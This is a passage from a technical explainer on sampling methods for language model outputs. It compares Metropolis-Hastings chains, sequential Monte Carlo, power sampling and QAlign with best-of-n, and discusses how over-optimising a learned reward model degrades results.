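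Gu and colleagues call these figures convergence steps, but they measure the time to a first success, which isn't the mixing time. A program that always returned the same stored 50-word text would succeed immediately and never get closer to the target distribution. When the model edits a text, a first success shows only that it can correct the length.

A chain can reach the target length quickly and still mix slowly. Suppose half of the model's 50-word summaries open with a court's verdict and half with the background to the case. Suppose also that edits usually fix the length in two steps but change the type of opening only once in 100 steps. A run that starts from a summary with the verdict first, and stops as soon as the length is right, will almost always return a summary of the same type. To return each type about half the time, the chain would have to continue for several hundred steps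 after it first reaches the right length.

### Why dependent chains mix slowly

A suffix chain rarely changes the opening of its reply. With 70-token replies and half of the candidates accepted, it replaces the first word at most about once in 140 steps. Those steps generate about 4,900 tokens, enough for 70 independent replies drawn from scratch. If each complies with probability p = 0.1, about seven of them would comply. Suffix proposals are more useful when fresh replies almost never comply but a new ending often fixes the problem.

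Chains can also get stuck in one group of similar replies, as they do with single-word edits. This is a main weakness of the method, according to He and colleagues. *Reasoning with Sampling* warns that a poor starting point or proposal can make the number of steps grow exponentially, and that long texts make the problem worse.

The acceptance rate is the easiest warning sign to monitor. A rate near zero means that the chain hardly moves, but a high rate doesn't mean that it mixes well, because the sampler also accepts every candidate if the model keeps returning the current reply unchanged. The rate differs between prompts because it depends on how much the scores of the model's replies vary. The setting that Faria and Smith tuned on mathematics problems may therefore have given different rates on their other datasets.

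Effective sample size is more informative. It estimates how many independent replies would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Here n is the number of recorded replies and ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart. If the word counts of neighbouring replies have a correlation of 0.9, and this shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 1,000 replies estimate the average word count about as precisely as 53 independent ones. The effective sample size depends on what the user measures. In the court example, word counts may vary freely while the opening stays the same, so the chain would have a large effective sample size for length and a tiny one for content.

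No calculation on a single chain can rule this out. A chain that has only visited summaries with the verdict first looks stable, and its samples contain no sign of the other half of the target. Running several chains from different starting points helps, but they can all miss the same group. If 90% of fresh replies open with the verdict, four chains that start from fresh replies will all start with the verdict first 66% of the time.

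### Sampling very rare replies

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* gives an idea of how many model calls careful sampling takes. The researchers used suffix proposals on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to find out how often it writes text that is hard to read. Each reply had 100 tokens, and the score depended on a standard readability index. They increased the strength of the score in ten stages, so that the chain began each stage close to its new target. They also ran a second series towards unusually easy text.

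Each chain took 40,000 steps per stage, and the researchers discarded the first 10%. They then calculated the Gelman-Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one and is close to 1 when the chains look alike. They dropped every stage where the statistic reached 1.1.

The whole procedure used about 400 million tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced few or no replies at the extremes, while the chains allowed estimates for replies many times rarer. But doubling the number of steps changed some estimates for the rarest replies by nearly 100%. The researchers conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

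They also had to cap the readability score. Some replies repeated a syllable dozens of times and got an extreme score, even though the model assigned them high probability. Once a chain reached such a reply, it rejected nearly every candidate. A very steep length score can cause the same problem. Raising the steepness in stages is a sensible way to limit it.

The readability experiment needs only an interface that continues a given opening, not token probabilities. A second experiment does require token probabilities, because it scores each text by its log probability.

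### Power sampling and prefetching

*Reasoning with Sampling* uses a different target, P(y|x)^α, which includes no outside score. When α is above 1, this power distribution favours replies to which the model already assigns high probability. In the paper's experiments, these replies were more often correct on mathematics and coding problems.

Lowering the temperature isn't equivalent to raising the whole reply's probability to the power α, because temperature changes each token's probability without accounting for what follows. Suppose a model opens with "No" 40% of the time and always ends that reply the same way, while it opens with "Yes" 60% of the time and then uses one of three equally likely endings. With α = 2, the "No" reply gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the three "Yes" replies together get 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so "No" is the more common opening. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights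 for the first word are 0.4² = 0.16 for "No" and 0.6² = 0.36 for "Yes", so "Yes" is more common.

The sampler works in blocks of 192 tokens. It extends the reply by one block, takes ten Metropolis-Hastings steps that rewrite the text from a random position, and then adds the next block. Each stage starts from text that already suits the previous target, which helps to avoid poor starting points. For N steps per block, a reply of T tokens and blocks of B tokens, the expected number of written tokens is about

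N × T² / (4B)

For the average reply of 679 tokens, sampling takes 8.84 times as much computation as writing one reply normally. Doubling the length of the reply quadruples the total. Accuracy stopped improving at about ten steps per block, and two steps came within three to four percentage points of that level. This plateau is only weak evidence that the chain had mixed, because accuracy depends on the final answer and many different replies give the same one.

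Power sampling needs token probabilities because P^α does not cancel against the proposal. *PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) speeds up power sampling but still needs those probabilities. Its program prepares candidates for several future steps before the sampler has accepted or rejected the earlier ones. It can do this because a new ending depends only on the text before the cut. If the next cut falls at or before the current one, that text will be the same whether or not the sampler accepts the current candidate, so the model can write the current and next endings at the same time.

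The program generates up to 20 candidates in one batch and then applies the original acceptance rule to them in order. Jiang and colleagues prove that this leaves the chain's transition probabilities unchanged. They tested the method with 100 steps per reply on five models and seven datasets. The median speedup was 1.71 times for power sampling and 1.91 times for EntropyCut, a variant that chooses where to cut by how uncertain the model is. A third sampler, MultiTryMH, had a median speedup of 2.33 times, although part of that came from more efficient code.

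The method saves time but not tokens. On a set of coding problems with Qwen3.5-9B, each batch completed about five steps in 18.4 seconds, while an ordinary step took 5.4 seconds. Most of the 20 candidates went unused, so a user who pays by the token could pay several times as much for a result that arrives 1.44 times as fast. Adding a rule that predicts which candidates the sampler will need sped up the program by a further factor of up to 1.37.

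The suffix sampler with target f × P could use a simpler version that doesn't need token probabilities. Until the sampler accepts a proposal, every proposal starts from the same current reply, so the program can request five suffix proposals at once, go through them in order and discard the rest after the first acceptance. A batch of five completes 4.1 steps on average at an acceptance rate of 10%, but only 1.9 at 50%.

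### Scoring unfinished replies

A length sampler normally scores a reply only when it is complete, by which time the model may have spent many tokens on a text that was already too long. Sequential Monte Carlo checks several replies while the model is still writing them:

1. Start a group of replies and let the model write the next sentence of each.
2. Compute a score for each unfinished text, and multiply its weight by the new score divided by the previous one.
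3. When the weights become too uneven, draw a new group from the current one in proportion to the weights, then make all the weights equal again. Promising texts may appear several times, and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. Continue until every reply is complete, then pick one in proportion to the final weights.

In the general formula of He and colleagues, the weight includes the model's probability for the new text divided by the proposal's probability for it. If the model itself writes the text, the two probabilities cancel, as in the suffix rule. Sequential Monte Carlo can then sample from f × P without token probabilities, as long as the interface can continue a partial reply.

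Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use such weights to generate text in *Sampling for Quality*. They decide when to resample by scaling the weights to add up to 1, then dividing 1 by the sum of their squares to get an effective sample size. Four texts with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 1.9 equally weighted texts. Resampling copies the best texts, which leaves the group less varied, so the researchers then rewrite some of the low-scoring copies with Metropolis-Hastings steps. These steps target a power distribution and require token probabilities.

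Scoring an unfinished text is the hard part. The ideal score is the average final score of all the replies that could follow from it. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate this average in the Metropolis-Hastings steps by having the model continue the text several times and averaging the scores. For a 50-word summary, a program could finish each partial summary five times and average the length scores, but the extra continuations would multiply the number of tokens. A score that needs fewer tokens could compare the number of words so far with the number the model typically still writes from that point.

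In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) analyse how accurate these partial scores must be. They measure accuracy by the Bellman error, the relative difference between the score of an unfinished text and the average score of its one-step extensions. If a partial summary scores 0.30 and the versions extended by one sentence score 0.33 on average, the error is 10%.

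Zhu and Lu first prove a lower bound for any algorithm that can only continue partial texts and request scores for them. If one step can change the score by a factor of up to L, then in the worst case the number of operations grows at least as fast as L^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. This is about a million for L = 2 and 30 sentences. With a Bellman error of at most ε, the lower bound falls to (1 + ε)^(2T/3), which is only about 2 for 30 sentences and ε = 1/30. They also prove that when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the number of operations sequential Monte Carlo needs grows only polynomially with T.

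They compare this with a Metropolis-Hastings sampler that uses partial scores to build each candidate. At every sentence, it draws a pool of possible continuations and picks one in proportion to its score. It also records how much these choices have favoured the finished text, as a running product w. It then accepts or rejects the whole reply with probability

α = min(1, [f(y')/w'] / [f(y)/w])

This corrects exactly for the guidance without token probabilities. In the analysis, the computation needed for sequential Monte Carlo is proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the distance from the target, while the number of Metropolis-Hastings steps grows only with log(1/δ). Reducing the distance from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes 100 times as much computation with sequential Monte Carlo but only about twice as many Metropolis-Hastings steps. However, the pool has to grow with T², so each step takes a lot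 of computation for long texts.

Zhu and Lu's guarantees require scores that stay positive and change by a limited factor at each step. They don't cover an exact word count, because a hard constraint can drop the score to zero. They also matter less for a 50-word summary, which may have only three sentences, than for a long report. Neither guided method works with a model that can't continue a partial reply.

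## When is sampling better than picking the highest-scoring reply?

Sampling from the target distribution takes many model calls, so a user who wants only one good 50-word summary can use best-of-n instead. Sampling is better for estimating how often the model's 50-word summaries leave out a court's verdict, because that estimate requires replies that differ from the model's ordinary output only in length.

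With a pass-or-fail score, the two methods give the same result. If a program draws ten replies and picks at random among those that comply, its choice is an exact draw from the hard target whenever at least one complies. With a graded score, the methods differ. In the toy example, the best of ten draws is A with probability 0.65, B with 0.34 and C with 0.01, and A's share approaches 1 as the number of draws grows. The soft target stays fixed at 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and running the chain longer only brings its distribution closer to that target.

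### Word counts and learned rewards

A word counter measures length exactly, but a model can reach 50 words by padding a summary or breaking off mid-sentence. Drawing more replies doesn't make this problem worse. Every 50-word reply gets the same top score, so padded replies make up the same share of the 50-word replies picked as of all the 50-word replies the model writes.

A reward model only estimates quality, and drawing more replies usually turns up a higher score. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores too highly, so that it outscores every sound reply. The highest-scoring reply then has this flaw about 1% of the time with 10 draws, 63% with 1,000, and 98% with 4,096. Researchers call this problem over-optimisation or reward hacking.

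Sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With f = exp(r/β) and β = 1, flawed replies that score 3 points above all the others make up 2% of the target distribution, however many steps the chain takes. If they score 10 points above the others, they make up 96%. Raising β to 2 cuts that 96% to 13%, but it also weakens the preference for replies that are actually better.

### The link to reinforcement learning

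A short derivation shows why reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base distribution aims at the soft target with f = exp(r/β). The training looks for a distribution q over replies that maximizes

(average of r under q) − β × KL(q‖P)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q/P). Dividing by β and combining the two terms gives

average under q of log[exp(r/β) P / q] = log Z − KL(q‖π)

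Here π is the soft target, exp(r/β) P / Z. Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals π, so π is the optimum.

Training must approximate this optimum for all prompts with one set of weights, while a sampler approximates it for one prompt at a time without changing the weights. Faria and Smith use this difference to motivate QAlign. *ETS* also samples from this optimum without training, by estimating the effect of the reward while the model generates text.

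Markovic-Voronov and colleagues compared their reward-guided sequential Monte Carlo sampler with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. With Qwen2.5-7B, the sampler outperformed GRPO, scoring 87.8% on the HumanEval coding problems and 78.4% on the MATH500 mathematics problems. Because the sampler uses one target to generate text and another to revise it, these results support reward-guided generation more than exact sampling.

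Faria and Smith show that if rewards are normally distributed, best-of-n has the same typical reward as the soft target at a particular β, which falls as n rises. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives β = 0.45 for the best of 64 and 0.32 for the best of 1,024. Drawing more replies is thus like lowering the penalty for moving away from the base distribution. Only the typical rewards match, because the spread of best-of-n's rewards shrinks as n grows and the target's does not.

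### QAlign against best-of-n

In their first experiment, Faria and Smith used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 4,096 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a reward model on pairs of Llama's own solutions, chosen using the correct answers, and tuned β so that the chain accepted about half of its candidates. Best-of-n improved at first and led QAlign for a time, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. Majority vote, which returns the most common final answer, soon stopped improving.

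The same reward model was less useful on GSM-Symbolic, which alters such problems by changing the numbers and adding redundant clauses. On that dataset, QAlign with enough computation matched majority vote, which uses no reward model. However, the paper's introduction lists majority vote among the methods that QAlign beat on both datasets.

In the second experiment, Faria and Smith used Tülu 3 8B before its preference training, a general-purpose reward model and 1,024 replies per question. They also tested a version trained on 271,000 preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model's weights to favour the preferred reply in each pair. The table shows accuracy in percent.

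| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

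TruthfulQA contains misleading questions, MMLU-Redux tests general and academic knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. IFEval replies have no short final answer to count, so the voting methods and QAlign return the reply that shares the most wording with the others, as measured by ROUGE.

QAlign's average is slightly higher than the DPO model's because of its scores on TruthfulQA and MATH500. The DPO model is ahead on the other three benchmarks, by less than a point on each. Still, QAlign roughly matched preference training without changing the model's weights.

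### Weighted voting as a fairer control

QAlign's 13.6-point lead over best-of-n reflects both sampling and voting, since QAlign takes a vote over the replies in its chain. A plain majority vote over independent draws, with no reward model, beat best-of-n by 8.8 points.

Weighted voting is a closer comparison because it uses the same rewards and aims at the same target. It uses importance weighting, which weights each independent draw from the model by its score f(y). Suppose ten draws in the toy example contain one A, three Bs and six Cs, with scores of 1, 1/3 and 1/9. The total weights are 1, 1 and 0.67, matching the soft target's proportions. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, derive both kinds of vote from this target. Replies from a converged chain get equal votes, and independent draws from the model get votes in proportion to their scores.

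QAlign beat weighted voting by 7.9 points on average, but most of that gap comes from IFEval, where weighting the votes lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 49.5%. On the other four benchmarks, QAlign led by an average of 3.3 points.

Importance weighting works badly when a few replies have most of the weight. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of β, 1,024 draws are equivalent to about 377 equally weighted ones, or only about 19 if the standard deviation is 2β. In the extreme case, one reply outweighs all the others and the weighted vote becomes best-of-n. This convergence can't fully explain the IFEval result, because best-of-n scored 59.3% there, about ten points higher than the weighted vote. The 3.3-point lead is therefore the safer estimate of what the chain adds.

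Faria and Smith argue that the chain does better when the model seldom writes high-reward replies, because independent draws can't build on a promising opening. They gave each method the same number of replies, so QAlign generated about half as many tokens as the others. With the same number of tokens, the other methods would have had about half as many replies, though they could have drawn them all at once.

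Importance weighting can also produce a single reply. The program draws n replies and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. This is called soft best-of-n. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) notes that with a large enough n, it approximates the soft target as closely as desired.

A black-box user can apply weighting with only complete replies and a score, as with a redraw chain, but it doesn't work for edited replies. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that when replies come from some other distribution q, the weight must also include the ratio P/q, and that without those probabilities the weights are only heuristic.

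### How often best-of-n gets worse

Other researchers have seen the same rise and fall on GSM8K. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues found it with several base models and the OASST reward model, and proved that best-of-n can degrade once n passes a threshold. Their alternative, a form of rejection sampling that guards against errors in the reward model, didn't degrade. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports the rise and fall, but argues that this kind of safeguard is too conservative because it can reject better replies just for being somewhat unusual.

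Whether best-of-n gets worse as n grows depends on how common very large reward-model errors are. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) treat each score as the reply's true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a higher score is always better evidence of quality, so best-of-n keeps improving. If very large errors are more common, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, and best-of-n eventually does no better than picking a reply at random. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which falls between these two cases, best-of-n levels off.

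Their measurements suggest that best-of-n failures are uncommon at moderate n. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 replies per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the coding benchmark MBPP+, the top-scoring eighth of replies was correct less often than the average reply. In one of these six, accuracy clearly rose and then fell, peaking at n = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, best-of-n did worse from the start than picking a reply at random.

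Gui and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 8B reward model on MATH-500, using up to 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B. They found no statistically supported decline in accuracy when the reward model was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four answers per problem and had fallen by 6.0 points at 256. The change in input format may have contributed to this fall, because hiding the question while keeping the usual format caused no clear decline.

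This makes it hard to generalize from best-of-n's 31.6% on MATH500 in the QAlign experiments. Faria and Smith also used a Tülu 3 8B reward model, but they used a different model to generate the answers and took four times as many draws. Either difference could matter, as could the way each team formatted the input. A curve that is still rising at 256 draws could still fall by 1,024.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a theoretical reason why best-of-n works well. They measure quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen reply beats an ordinary one. By this measure, no method that only draws and scores replies can do much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Such an n is large enough to find good replies but small enough to avoid picking replies that the reward model overrates.

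They also propose a simple change that removes the decline. The program draws many replies and returns a random one from the top-scoring 1/M, instead of the single best. As the number of draws grows, this approaches sampling from a hard target whose constraint is "a reward in the top 1/M", so no reply becomes more than M times as likely as it is under the model. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 replies is flawed, so with M = 10, flawed replies make up at most 1% of that target. The user still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n isn't a concern.

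### Where search does as well or better

In 2026, He and colleagues used MATH500 to compare methods that rely on the model's own probabilities instead of a reward model. Choosing the most probable of n complete solutions beat the Metropolis-Hastings sampler from *Reasoning with Sampling*. It also matched sequential Monte Carlo and beat replica exchange, which runs linked chains for texts of different lengths and swaps material between them.

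The ranking changed when He and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of several samples was correct. Replica exchange solved fewer problems than sequential Monte Carlo at first, but more as the number of samples grew, because its solutions were more varied. They conclude that best-of-n may be enough when the exact target distribution doesn't matter, and that sampling is useful when diversity is important.

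*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares methods at equal computation on Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The baseline averaged 53.2%. A Markov chain method that repeatedly erased and rewrote one block averaged 53.9%, majority vote 54.2%, best-of-n 55.5% and sequential Monte Carlo 57.5%. The gap between the Markov chain method and sequential Monte Carlo, both sampling methods, was larger than the gap between either one and best-of-n.

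The choice of score also matters. Cheng and colleagues paired four scores, all computed by the language model itself, with search, sampling and voting on MATH500, and no score was best with every method. They used only one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, but the result is a reason to test a score together with the method that will use it.

When algorithms have to score unfinished replies, those designed to sample can even achieve a higher reward than those designed to maximize it, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows with a constructed case.

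### Choosing a method for the task

The choice depends on how many replies the user needs and how closely the score matches what the user wants.

| Task | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One reply of an exact length | Redraw until one complies, or edit if redraws keep missing | All compliant replies have the same score |
| One reply, with a score that measures the goal itself, such as the speed of a correct program | Best-of-n | A higher score really is better |
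| One reply, with a learned reward | Best-of-n with n tuned on examples of known quality, or a random pick from the top-scoring fraction | Both limit the effect of the reward model's errors |
| A question with a short final answer | Majority or weighted vote, or a chain if good replies are rare | Many replies can support the same answer |
| Measuring how often constrained replies have some feature | Compliant redraws, weighted draws or a valid chain | The other features must keep the model's own frequencies |
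| A varied set of replies, such as inputs for testing software | Sampling from the target | Best-of-n favours the same few high-scoring replies |
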